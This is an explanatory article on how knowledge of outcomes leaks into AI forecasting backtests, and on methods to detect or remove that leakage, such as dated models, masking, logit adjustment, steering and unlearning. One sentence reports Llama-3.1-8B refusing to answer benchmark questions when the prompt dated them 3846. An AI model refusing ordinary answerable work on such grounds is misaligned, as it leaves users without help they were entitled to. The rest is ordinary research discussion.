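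Eliseev and Seleznev read a random sample of the answers for these two dates. For 2008, DeepSeek-V3.1 often argued that the risk of recession outweighed the risk of inflation because interest rates were already low. This argument is sensible and contains nothing from after the cutoff. But when the same statistics carried the date 2030, the model considered inflation the greater risk, a difference that an auditor reading only the 2008 answers would have missed.

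Much of what the models used was probably background knowledge rather than the outcome. Mentioning the recovery violated the instruction's May 2018 cutoff, but the pandemic was already well known in May 2021, so the mention didn't reveal what happened over the following year. Such knowledge can spoil a backtest even if no outcome leaks, an effect Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. A model that forecasts from a past date was trained on thousands of articles about that period. When it forecasts from today, it may have no information about recent months beyond what the prompt contains, so it will probably do worse than the backtest suggested.

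A model could pass without having followed the instruction. For example, it could ignore only information from more than a year after the cutoff. Both versions would then use the same year of forbidden information, and their forecasts would match.

The second assumption needs its own check, because a date in the prompt can change a model's answers even when it is irrelevant to the question. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six open models on benchmarks such as maths and coding problems, varying only the date in the system prompt between 2024 and 2026. Switching from one date to another changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, and moving the date by a single day changed 4.3%. Some dates far from the present caused bigger problems. Llama-3.1-8B often refused to answer when the prompt gave the year as 3846, on the grounds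 that its knowledge ended in 2023.

An invented date could change a forecast for reasons unrelated to memory. Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts across different future dates and found that Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month in the prompt. This casts doubt on comparisons between different months, such as November 2008 and February 2030, but large differences remained when the researchers matched the months. For the statistics from February 2025, changing from one future date to another moved some forecasts about as much as changing from the true date to 2030, so the test provides little evidence about leakage in that quarter.

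Sensitivity to dates alone is unlikely to explain the results for 2008 and 2021. In the experiments by Zahran and colleagues, the changes mostly cancelled out, and the models' overall scores moved by a median of only 2.3 percentage points. But in the fake date tests, the true date lowered all three models' growth forecasts during a recession and raised them during a recovery.

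## Detecting leakage by comparing models trained up to different dates

Fake date tests vary the prompt given to one model. Researchers can also keep the prompt the same and compare two models, only one of which had the outcome in its training data. Ideally, both models would have the same architecture, training procedure and amount of training text, and differ only in the date at which the text stops. The difference between their scores would then be an estimate of how much training on text from the later period improves the score.

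Suppose researchers train one model on text up to December 2024 and another on text up to June 2025. They ask both about several hundred events from the first half of 2025, including the Aldermere election, and several hundred from the second half, which neither model could have seen. The average Brier scores might be as follows.

| Events | Text to December 2024 | Text to June 2025 | Difference |
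|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| July–December 2025 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

On the later events, the second model's advantage of 0.02 must come from greater ability or more recent background knowledge. If these help it equally on the earlier events, leakage accounts for the remaining 0.05 of its advantage there. This estimate includes the effect of everything the model learned from the first half of 2025, so it doesn't separate knowledge of the outcomes from other news of those months.

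### Building models that stop at a date

*DatedGPT* comes close to this design. It has twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters each, one with a cutoff at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. Yan and Tang's group trained each model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, so the later models did not get more training than the earlier ones. Training each model took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

Training one model on text in date order and saving a copy, called a checkpoint, at the end of each year takes less computation than training a separate model for each date. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built two families of models this way, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with checkpoints from 1999 to 2024. But later checkpoints have been trained on more text, and sometimes better text. Old text was so scarce that the 1999 ChronoBERT was trained on the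 same 7 billion tokens more than 70 times. From 2013 the researchers added pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the models became noticeably better at predicting text. A comparison of the 2011 and 2015 checkpoints would therefore mix the effect of later knowledge with that of better data.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens of text in date order. The run took about 28,000 GPU-hours and produced yearly checkpoints from 2013 to 2024.

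Researchers check such models for leakage by asking about events before and after their training cutoffs. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, had 26 versions of ChronoGPT complete sentences about six major events, including the Enron scandal and the release of ChatGPT. The models gave the right word in 76 of the 80 cases where the event came before the model's cutoff, and in none of the 76 where it came after. This test would catch a large leak, but it covers only six famous events, and a model that fails to recall an event may still have learned something about it.

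*DatedGPT* also uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity on company headlines began to rise steadily around the cutoff. This check covers many more events, but a few leaked documents would hardly change the average.

### How later text gets in

Later edits to old web pages can get past filters on training data, just as they get past a search engine's date filter. Financial databases have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues note that Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer show the original figures. *DatedGPT* filters pages by the date Common Crawl saved its copy. A copy saved in 2015 may be of a page written in the 1990s, but it cannot contain edits from 2016.

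Documents in archives can also have the wrong dates. He et al. warn that software for digitizing print can misread a date and place an article in the wrong year. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, found 28 files of Federal Reserve minutes stored under dates 3 to 66 days before the minutes came out.

Instruction tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests from example conversations, is another source of leakage because people or language models have usually written the examples recently. For ChronoGPT, He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check examples for anything unknown or unimportant before 2000, and kept about 425,000 that it passed with the highest confidence.

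Kelly and colleagues had GPT-5 nano remove statements that could become outdated, which is different from removing information from after a model's cutoff. Their prompt gives "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as an example of a statement to keep, because it will remain true. But React 18, a version of a software library, came out in 2022, so the sentence would leak future information to a model with a 2013 cutoff.

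*DatedGPT* uses a stricter method. A language model writes questions and answers from each year's documents, and a script rejects any that contain words not in the source, apart from common function words. But a recent model also chose the documents, so hindsight could still affect which old texts the dated models learned from.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Most evaluators have to work with commercial models and their stated cutoffs. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish these dates to tell users when answers become unreliable, and don't guarantee that the model has no later information. The date may cover only the main training data, and examples of users' preferences collected afterwards may add a little newer information. System prompts can also add newer information. The one for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025,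 although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

A model's release date is a firmer limit, since its weights rarely change after that. Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, but for a new model that gap takes up much of the clean period.

A model's stated cutoff can also be later than its effective cutoff. Qian and colleagues estimated effective cutoffs from models' accuracy on dated economic facts, averaged over two quarters at a time. The effective cutoff is the last quarter in which this average stays above the midpoint between the model's 2015–2020 accuracy and chance. If a model got 75% right in those years and chance is 27%, the threshold is 51%.

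Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on figures from after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. It still claimed to know figures up to early 2023. Its lookahead propensity for stock returns also faded well before the stated cutoff. However, these tests use monthly statistics and daily prices, so they don't rule out that the model learned about major events from 2022 and 2023.

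When the training data is public, researchers can search it directly. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the main training data of OLMo-2, an open model, for 14-word passages from Federal Reserve documents. They found passages from 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and from none released in 2023 or later. The latest document they found was from 2 November 2022, about a year before the stated cutoff of December 2023.

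### Recalling growth from a date

*Reading or Remembering?* uses models trained up to different dates to measure how much other models remember. In one set of recall queries, the model is given a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and has to say whether the first official estimate of US GDP growth was above or below 2%. In another, it is given the date of one of 74 changes in the Federal Reserve's interest rate and has to say whether the rate was raised or lowered.

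Arunkumar and colleagues read the probabilities each model assigned to the two possible answers. For GDP, they scored each model by how often it favoured "above" more strongly for a randomly chosen strong quarter than for a randomly chosen weak one. A score of 0.5 is what chance would give, and 1 is perfect.

They tested seven open models released in 2024, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which scored between 0.66 and 0.83. As a baseline, they answered each question with a ChronoGPT checkpoint whose training data ended before the outcome was published. This baseline scored 0.48. They also ran four fixed checkpoints on every question.

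| ChronoGPT's training text ends in | All 100 quarters | Outcomes it could have seen | Outcomes it could not have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.64 | 0.71 (47 quarters) | 0.59 (53) |
| 2015 | 0.62 | 0.60 (63) | 0.66 (37) |
| 2019 | 0.51 | 0.51 (79) | 0.70 (21) |
| 2024 | 0.64 | 0.64 (99) | n/a (1) |

If the checkpoints had memorized outcomes, they should score higher on outcomes they could have seen than on those they could not. Only the 2011 checkpoint did, and the margin of error on every difference included zero. The 2019 checkpoint scored 0.70 on outcomes it could not have seen. It may have associated certain dates or periods with strong growth, so a score well above 0.5 does not prove memorization.

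The quarters in the two columns also come from different periods. A cleaner test is to compare an earlier and a later checkpoint only on outcomes published between their cutoffs. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.62 between the 2011 and 2015 checkpoints, and fell from 0.57 to 0.30 between the 2015 and 2019 checkpoints. With only 16 quarters in each comparison, neither change is strong evidence.

### Why 100 quarters are fewer than they seem

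Strong and weak quarters come in runs. A model that has learned only that 2008 was a bad year will get several answers right, so counting them as independent would exaggerate the evidence. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore resampled whole calendar years to calculate margins of error.

They also tested whether the scores matched the right dates by shifting the sequence of outcomes against the sequence of scores. For example, a shift of one year compares the scores for 2005 with the outcomes for 2006. This keeps the runs intact but breaks the link between each score and its own outcome. If the original alignment matches better than the shifted ones, the model probably has information about particular years. With only 25 years, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 25, or 0.04.

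All seven newer models reached this limit, and six scored significantly higher than the baseline after correcting for seven comparisons. This is good evidence that they memorized which years had strong growth. There is no clear evidence that they memorized individual quarters, because their scores within a single year were only 0.53–0.62.

The 2015 ChronoGPT checkpoint also reached the limit of 0.04, and none of the newer models was significantly better than the 2024 checkpoint after the correction. The newer models may have memorized more than ChronoGPT has, but 100 quarters are too few to show it.

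The interest-rate queries were less useful. A baseline made from *DatedGPT* models scored 0.79 on the 31 changes it covered, although none of those models could have seen the outcomes. The newer models scored between 0.64 and 0.95. The top score, from Qwen2.5-14B, suggests that the model had memorized outcomes. But the researchers could not explain the baseline's high score, and they drew no conclusion from this test.

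### Membership scores

A membership score estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The usual assumption is that a model gives very low probabilities to fewer tokens in a text it was trained on. One common score, Min-K%, is the average log probability of the 20% of tokens in the text that the model rates least likely. A higher average suggests that the model was trained on the text.

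Arunkumar and colleagues could check this against their search of OLMo-2's training data. Min-K% tended to score the documents they had found there higher than the others, reaching 0.77 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance. But the training data included nearly all the short policy statements up to 2022 and only about a third of the longer minutes. Statements are repetitive and easy to predict, so Min-K% could get this result just by distinguishing statements from minutes. Among documents of the same kind from the same year, it reached 0.54, not significantly better than chance.

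The ChronoGPT checkpoints showed a similar problem with dates. Documents from before a checkpoint's cutoff usually looked less familiar, as measured by average token probability, than later documents the model could not have seen. The Federal Reserve's language had changed, and the later wording was apparently easier to predict.

The same problem may also affect the January 2026 version of *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, which measured the familiarity of headlines in much the same way. The problem may be smaller there because headlines differ from central-bank documents, but a headline can still score as familiar even if the model was not trained on it.

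### What memory added to a GDP forecast

Arunkumar and colleagues then tested whether memory improved a forecast. Their forecasting system estimated GDP growth and inflation for the current quarter from economic data available at the time. A language model rated the latest Federal Reserve document on five scales, such as inflation risk and how restrictive policy was, and the system added these ratings to its data. If a model had memorized what happened next, its ratings might improve the forecast more than the ChronoGPT baseline's ratings would.

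The researchers made 150 monthly forecasts for 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024. With ratings from the seven newer models and the 2024 ChronoGPT checkpoint, the typical error for GDP ranged from 0.9% larger to 3.4% smaller than with the baseline's ratings, and none of these differences was statistically significant. For inflation, it ranged from 4.2% larger to 0.9% smaller, and no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

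Memory may still improve forecasts by too little for this test to detect reliably. The GDP forecasts would have had to improve by 8.8–13.1% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The results also depended heavily on the pandemic years. Without 2021, the range was from 0.3% larger to 5.1% larger, and without 2020 it was from no difference to 7.7% smaller. Memory is unlikely to explain this swing, because the 2011 checkpoint, which could not know any of the outcomes, also did worse against the baseline when the researchers left out 2021.

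The forecasting system also predicted GDP poorly, with a slightly larger error than a running average of past growth. The language models weren't asked for a forecast, so any memory could affect the forecast only through five ratings of a document. This leaves much less room for leakage than asking a model directly for a probability.

Yes-or-no forecasting questions could give a more sensitive test because there are many more of them. Suppose the difference between two models' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.25. Detecting a Brier score difference of 0.07 with 80% probability would then require about 100 independent questions, and detecting a difference of 0.02 would require about 1,200.

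### Conflicting results on stock returns

*DatedGPT* reports that knowledge of later text adds 26.4 basis points to the return its models predict from headlines. This sounds like nearly all of the 28.3 basis points that the clean models achieved, but the two figures measure different things. If f is the label from a model that had not seen the outcome and b is the label from the 2024 model, the researchers fit

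next-day return = β₁f + β₂(b − f) + company and date effects.

The 26.4 comes from β₂. Rearranging the first two terms gives (β₁ − β₂)f + β₂b, so β₂ measures what the 2024 model's label adds when the other label is already known. A second label often helps even without leakage, so two models with no leakage could also produce a positive β₂ if their errors differ. Training two models with the same cutoff but different random starting weights would show how much of the 26.4 arises without leakage. The direct comparison is a rise of 4.7 basis points, from 28.3 to 33.0.

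When Kelly and colleagues built portfolios from their models' embeddings of news from 2014 to May 2020, however, the final checkpoint did no better than the checkpoints whose training data ended before each year of news. But when *DatedGPT* asked the 4-billion-parameter model directly whether headlines were good or bad, the final checkpoint did better than the earlier ones, with 32.7 basis points against 29.6.

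The method may explain the difference. Kelly and colleagues turned embeddings into portfolios using a statistical procedure fitted to earlier months. A model's memory of one company's gains would help only if it changed the embedding in a way the procedure had already learned to use. The two tests also covered different years, and one predicted returns a month ahead while the other predicted them a day ahead.

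Songrun He and colleagues got a similar result with embeddings. The portfolio based on ChronoBERT had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of 4.80, and the one based on Llama 3.1, a much larger model trained on later text, had a ratio of 4.90. The difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that lookahead bias is modest in this task, but note that it depends on the model and the application.

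### Weaker models and less to remember

Dated models are still much weaker than ordinary ones. The 4-billion-parameter dated model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and language. Gemma-3-4B, an unrestricted model of about the same size, averaged 69.2%, and Gemma-3-1B matched the dated model with a quarter of the parameters. The 11-point gap between the two 4-billion-parameter models is hard to reconcile with Kelly and colleagues' claim that removing lookahead bias reduces performance very little.

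Differences in ability make it difficult to compare a model trained only up to a set date with an ordinary one. When He and colleagues asked models to judge headlines directly, the portfolio based on ChronoGPT, the dated model, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, and the one based on Llama-3.2-3B had 1.76. They infer that at least 54% of the Llama model's performance would remain without leakage, because ChronoGPT is also smaller and had less training, which may explain part of the gap. But Llama-3.2-1B had a ratio of only 0.38 even though its training data also covered the test period, so differences in ability can outweigh the benefit of having seen the outcomes.

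Small models also remember less. Qian and colleagues found that the dated models they tested answered economic questions at close to chance on both sides of their cutoffs, while GPT-5 got 76% right. Leakage measured in a dated model may therefore greatly understate leakage in the largest commercial models. It could also overstate it if a stronger model already forecasts so well that knowing the outcome improves its score less. Checking this requires a large model trained up to a past date. Ye and colleagues cite a 13-billion-parameter model called Talkie whose training data stops at 1930, but a comparison requires models with at least two different cutoffs.

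### Live benchmarks and frozen archives

Live benchmarks avoid this problem because they can test the largest models on events that haven't happened yet. They measure how well a model forecasts, but not how much leakage inflated its score on older questions. Researchers need a comparison on the older questions themselves to measure that inflation.

*Hindcast* uses a frozen Reddit archive and models older than the events, which makes it a compromise between a live test and an ordinary backtest. Researchers get scores immediately and can compare different models on the same evidence. The test set has 216 questions, most with a forecast date of 31 January 2026, the last day of the archive. The median question closed 23 days after the forecast date, so the test provides little evidence about long-range forecasts.

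Ye and colleagues may have introduced some hindsight when they chose their questions. They had a language model rate how strongly earlier Reddit posts supported the outcome that occurred, and kept only the questions with strong support. This probably removed some questions on which Reddit was misleading, so the test may exaggerate how much searching Reddit helps. Search still hurt forecasts on entertainment questions, many of which asked whether a song would reach number one. The models treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence of success, although most songs never reach number one.

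The search engine could also introduce later knowledge, even if every post has the right date. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6", limited the results to before 2020, and got articles about US politics, probably because of the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. *Hindcast* ranks posts with an embedding model from 2025, which matters little for events in 2026 but could matter more if researchers used the same model to replay much older questions.

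Ye and colleagues say that new questions will keep the test ahead of each new model's cutoff. But the training data of a model with a June 2026 cutoff includes about five months of events that are missing from the archive. A fair test of that model would need questions that resolved after June and an archive that extends at least that far.

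## Removing outcome knowledge and checking that it has gone

Evaluators who test new models on old questions need to keep the outcomes from affecting the forecasts. Telling the model to ignore them works poorly, so researchers have tried changing the text the model reads, the scores it gives to possible next tokens, its activations and its weights. Only a change to the weights could remove an outcome from the model. The other methods are meant to stop it from affecting the answer.

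### Masking the text

Masking replaces names, dates and figures in the prompt so that the model can't connect the text with its training data. In one version, called entity neutering, a language model masks and rephrases a text until another model can no longer identify the company. A seminar abstract on the Universidad de Chile website reports that, in a test on more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other models identified the companies in the neutered text no more often than chance.

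Lopez-Lira and colleagues used the same method on the opening statements of earnings calls from 2006 to 2023 and got a very different result. GPT-4o named the right company for all 196 calls by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, 66% of calls by large companies in general and 31% of calls by small ones. The masked text of a call by Ethan Allen, an American furniture company, mentioned a retail division, design centers, delayed shipments and a change in the tax laws, but no names, dates or figures. GPT-4o answered that it was Ethan Allen in the first quarter of 2018.

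Length probably explains much of the difference, since a long statement contains more clues than a news item. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o single masked headlines about the largest companies, it correctly identified the company 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a random guess. With a month of headlines at once, it did so 56% of the time.

Naming the company doesn't prove that the model used the outcome. In another test, the researchers reduced each headline to one masked sentence about its likely effect on the business. GPT-4o recognized Apple from 46% of these sentences for headlines before its training cutoff and 39% for headlines after it, when it could not have learned what happened next. It recognized Nvidia less than 1% of the time before the cutoff, so it may have guessed Apple whenever a sentence sounded like technology news. Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat a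 correct identification as proof that later information can affect the masked task. It is safer to conclude that the model could connect the text with whatever it remembered about the company.

When a mask hides the company, the model may still use what it learned about the industry. GPT-4o identified the correct industry out of five for 62% of the masked sentences about consumer companies. But if the mask also hides the industry, the text may contain little to base a forecast on.

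### When hiding the name improves the forecast

Masking improved the backtest results in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023), although it should make them worse if leakage inflates a backtest. Glasserman and Lin asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad for a company's shares, then simulated buying after good news and betting against the shares after bad news. They masked the headlines by replacing the company's name and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah". The table gives average daily returns in basis points.

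| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Before the cutoff | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| Thomson Reuters | Before the cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Collected from the web | After the cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Thomson Reuters | After the cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Glasserman and Lin reason that knowing the next day's return can only help, so something else the model associated with the company names must have hurt. They attribute this to a "distraction effect", in which general knowledge about a company interferes with how the model reads the news. Only the pre-cutoff difference for Thomson Reuters was statistically significant at the 5% level. After the cutoff, the two sets of headlines gave conflicting results, so it is unclear whether distraction also affects forecasts of events the model has not learned about.

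Some of the distraction may come from knowledge of later events. GPT-3.5 judged Pfizer's planned purchase of Allergan, another drug company, to be bad for Allergan's shares, but judged it to be good when Allergan's name was masked. The shares rose 6% at first, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. If the original forecast reflected the collapse, later information made it a worse forecast of the next day's move. The example is far from conclusive, since the masking method would have left Pfizer's name and the $160 billion price in the headline, which is enough to identify Allergan. But it shows why a better score after masking doesn't rule out leakage in the original forecast.

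### What else masking removes

Masking can also remove evidence that a forecaster could legitimately have used. An announcement of 10,000 layoffs may signal deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but careful cost control at a profitable technology company. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, point out that after masking, both announcements become "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees".

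To measure this loss of predictive power separately from leakage, the researchers used earnings calls from after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff. The model scored how likely each company was to have its credit rating downgraded within a year. With the original text, a score one standard deviation higher went with a 6.1 percentage point higher chance of a downgrade. This fell to 4.7 points when standard software masked the text and to 4.9 with entity neutering. GPT-4o-mini could still name 67% of the companies after the software's masking, but only 9% after entity neutering. Entity neutering therefore hid far more of the companies' identities, while the two methods lost about the same amount of predictive power.

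Wu and colleagues also asked the model to quote the evidence for its judgements. They attribute about 41% of the loss to evidence that disappeared or that the model no longer selected, and the rest to passages it still quoted but judged differently.

They then repeated the test on calls from the year before the cutoff, where leakage could have helped. The original text predicted downgrades no better than it had for calls after the cutoff, even when they shortened the horizon to three months. There seems to have been little leakage to remove. But the masked results were weaker, and an evaluator with only pre-cutoff data might have concluded that masking had removed some leakage.

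The difference between original and masked results is not a safe upper limit on lookahead bias, although the inventors of entity neutering treat it as one, according to Wu and colleagues. If masking removes a distraction as well as a leak, the gain from removing the distraction can offset the loss from removing the leak, making the difference smaller than the leak's effect.

### Adjusting the scores of tokens

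A model calculates the probability of each possible next token from scores called logits. The difference between the logits of two possible answers equals the log-odds of one against the other. Software can therefore change a forecast by adjusting the logits, without editing the text or the weights.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, do this with two small models. They train one further on the material to forget and the other on material to keep. For each token,

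adjusted score = large model's score + α × ("keep" model's score − "forget" model's score).

The number α sets the strength of the correction. The correction lowers a token's score if the "forget" model gives the token a much higher probability than the other small model does, and leaves the score unchanged if both give it the same probability.

For example, suppose the large model gives Tarnholm, the invented battery maker, a 66% chance of bankruptcy, and a forecaster in June 2024 would have said 30%. The "forget" model gives 60% and the "keep" model gives 30%. These are 0.41 and −0.85 in log-odds, so each unit of α lowers the large model's log-odds by about 1.25.

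| α | Adjusted log-odds | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 1 | −0.59 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 | −0.84 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −1.84 | 0.14 |

The right value here is 1.2, but an evaluator who doesn't know the honest forecast can't find that out. Too high a value creates an error in the other direction. *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) gives the example of a recession that people at the time thought had a 20% chance of happening. A model made to forget too strongly would give it less than 20%.

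Another version of the method forbids the tokens that the "forget" model favours most over the "keep" model. This can stop a model from writing a company's name, but it works poorly for estimating probabilities, because forbidding "yes" forces the answer to "no".

In the 2025 paper, Merchant and Levy tested both versions on company takeovers. From 294 large deals, they selected 41 that Gemma 3 27B remembered well and a smaller Gemma model mostly did not. They trained the small models on half of the deals at a time, told the large model that it was the end of the year before a deal, and asked which companies the buyer might consider. With either version, the large model named the real targets significantly less often. Its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.9% to 77.6% when they adjusted the token scores and to 75.1% when they forbade tokens.

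These deals were on a list drawn up in advance, whereas a backtest requires removing everything the model learned about a period, including indirect traces of the outcomes. Two dated models, one trained up to the forecast date and one trained beyond it, might serve as the "keep" and "forget" models. They could come from a different family than the large model, since *Divergence Decoding* reports that such pairs worked nearly as well. However, the dated models available so far have memorized little, so subtracting what they have memorized might leave most of the large model's memory in place.

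### Subtracting what the model remembers

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, use the large model's own memory instead of extra models. Their method, FinCAD, runs two prompts side by side. One contains a share's name, a date and financial data. The other leaves out the data and tells the model to recall what happened. Then

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory.

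The subtraction can work only if the second prompt gets the model to recall the outcome. The researchers therefore use an optimization program to test many instructions on up to 200 examples from 2005–2015 and keep the one with which the model most often recalls whether a share rose or fell over the following quarter.

Suppose α is 1 and the model gives Tarnholm a 66% chance of bankruptcy with the evidence and 90% from memory. The log-odds of these forecasts are about 0.66 and 2.20, so the adjusted log-odds are 2 × 0.66 − 2.20, or about −0.87, and the forecast falls to 30%. But if the memory prompt gives 50%, its log-odds are 0, so the formula doubles the original log-odds and raises the forecast from 66% to 79%.

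FinCAD avoids this by changing α for each share and date. It has the model complete the phrase "After [date], [share] stock went" and measures how strongly the model favours "up" or "down". FinCAD sets α to zero if the model is no more certain than usual about that share. Li, Wang and Ma reason that unusual certainty about one date suggests a memory, whereas the model's usual level of certainty reflects a general opinion of the company.

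In a test of the method, models traded five well-known technology shares, starting with $100,000 each time. For 2010–2020, the method reduced the final value of Qwen2.5-14B's Nvidia account from $1.09 million to $237,000. Across the five shares, final values fell by an average of 45% for Qwen and 19% for Phi-4.

Lower profits are weak evidence that the method removed memory. All five shares rose sharply during those years and the models could not bet on a fall, so any change that kept a model out of the market would also have reduced its profits. Results for 2025, after the models' cutoffs, do not settle this. Phi-4's trades did not change because α was zero every day, which left the method inactive. Qwen's results changed for only two of the five shares, and both improved slightly.

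The researchers tested how the subtraction affects other abilities by applying it at a fixed strength on five general benchmarks. For four models, the average score changed by between −1.7 and +2.2 points. For the fifth, DeepSeek-7B, it fell by 4.3 points, mainly because the model's score on school maths problems fell by 21 points.

The more relevant test is whether a corrected backtest better predicts later performance. Li, Wang and Ma ranked 11 models by how well they traded a fund that tracks the S&P 500, then compared the rankings for 2010–2020 and 2025. The correlation was 0.779 without correction, 0.846 with FinCAD, 0.547 with masking and 0.482 with a stronger instruction to ignore later information. The increase with FinCAD is weak evidence because the test covered only 11 models and one year of later trading, and the increase disappeared when the researchers left out Qwen2.5-14B.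 They describe FinCAD as only a partial remedy.

### Steering activations

Feature steering changes the model's internal state while it writes. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero at any moment. Researchers train it so that they can rebuild the original activations from the features. A single feature often matches something a person can name, such as years and dates. To steer the model, researchers fix one feature at a chosen value:

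steered activations = rebuilt activations + (chosen value − normal value) × d,

where d is the direction in which that feature moves the activations.

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, along with the date each market opened. They counted a model's answers as time-aware reasoning if it chose the market's favourite in all four attempts, and as lookahead bias if it chose the eventual outcome every time when that was not the favourite. They then searched the models for features that were active more often in one group than in the other.

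Steering did not reliably change the models' answers to these questions. This test is the closest in the paper to ordinary forecasting. Merchant and Levy suspect that a model may not have stored what people expected at the time, so steering it away from the outcome doesn't lead it to the old expectation.

The method worked better on open-ended questions. When asked as of 1 January 2021 which companies Microsoft would want to buy, Qwen named Activision Blizzard, whose takeover became public in January 2022, in seven of eight answers. With a time-awareness feature turned up, it did so in three of eight. But in one steered answer, the reasoning trace still mentioned the takeover and that it was not yet public on the supposed date, and the answer then listed other companies. Steering had made the model follow the instruction better without removing its knowledge of the deal, and Merchant and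 Levy likewise describe the effect as better compliance with instructions about time.

Turning down the features associated with lookahead bias had no useful effect. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Detection Without Correction*. In seven small models, they steered activations along a direction that a probe had used to detect false answers, but this corrected none of those answers. A feature that reveals leakage may therefore be useless for removing it.

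To allow for lucky guesses, Merchant and Levy estimated how often a model would name a takeover target without having learned of the deal, and subtracted that rate. They required each steered model to keep at least 90% of its normal score on two reasoning benchmarks, but they do not report whether steering preserves accuracy on events after the real training cutoff. The benchmark requirement missed at least one problem. A feature in Qwen reduced measured leakage partly by confusing the model about the date, while its answers remained coherent.

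### Forgetting or hiding

A developer can also fine-tune a model to forget certain facts by training it further until it stops producing them. This changes the weights but may not remove the facts from them. In a corollary, Lopez-Lira and colleagues extend their non-identification result to such models, so the answers alone cannot show whether the training removed an outcome or only stopped the model from stating it.

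A backtest score can still be right when fine-tuning only hides the outcome, provided every forecast matches the one the model would have made without the outcome in its training data. But fine-tuning uses particular questions and wordings, and the hidden knowledge may still affect forecasts on different ones.

The most direct check is to compare the fine-tuned model with one that never saw the material. *Divergence Decoding* does this on two standard benchmarks for unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. Many settings of the score adjustment were statistically indistinguishable from full retraining on a measure of whether a method removes too much or too little. Merchant and Levy then trained the large model to reproduce the adjusted scores, so that the adjustment became part of its weights. When they sampled many answers, the forgotten facts appeared no more often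 than in the retrained model on TOFU, one of the two benchmarks.

This is the strongest evidence for any of these methods, but it does not come from forecasts. In both benchmarks, the material to forget is a separate set of documents that the researchers already have. But news of an election or a bankruptcy, and of what followed from it, is scattered through the training data. Repeated sampling also tests only whether the model can state a fact, but a forecast may draw on knowledge that the model never states in an answer.

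Researchers could check for that kind of knowledge in other ways. They could train the model briefly on some of the removed outcomes and see whether others return, which would suggest that the removal had only hidden them. They could test the model's activations with a probe trained on different events. They could also rerun the regression that Gao, Jiang and Yan use to detect lookahead bias, although finding no bias would prove little because the regression can miss heavy leakage. None of the studies described here reports these checks on a model after removal.

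### Lost memory or lost skill

Forecasts may get worse after removal because the method removed outcome knowledge or because it damaged the model's ability to forecast. Post-cutoff questions can distinguish these explanations, since the model has no knowledge of their outcomes to remove. Suppose an evaluator has pre-cutoff and post-cutoff questions of equal difficulty and gets the following average Brier scores.

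| | Pre-cutoff | Post-cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| After removal, skill intact | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After removal, skill damaged | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Both corrected models score 0.20 on the pre-cutoff questions, the same as the original model without outcome knowledge. But the damaged model scores 0.25 when it has no outcomes to recall, no better than answering 0.5 every time, so its 0.20 still depends partly on remembered outcomes. An evaluator who checked only the pre-cutoff questions would have concluded that both removals succeeded.
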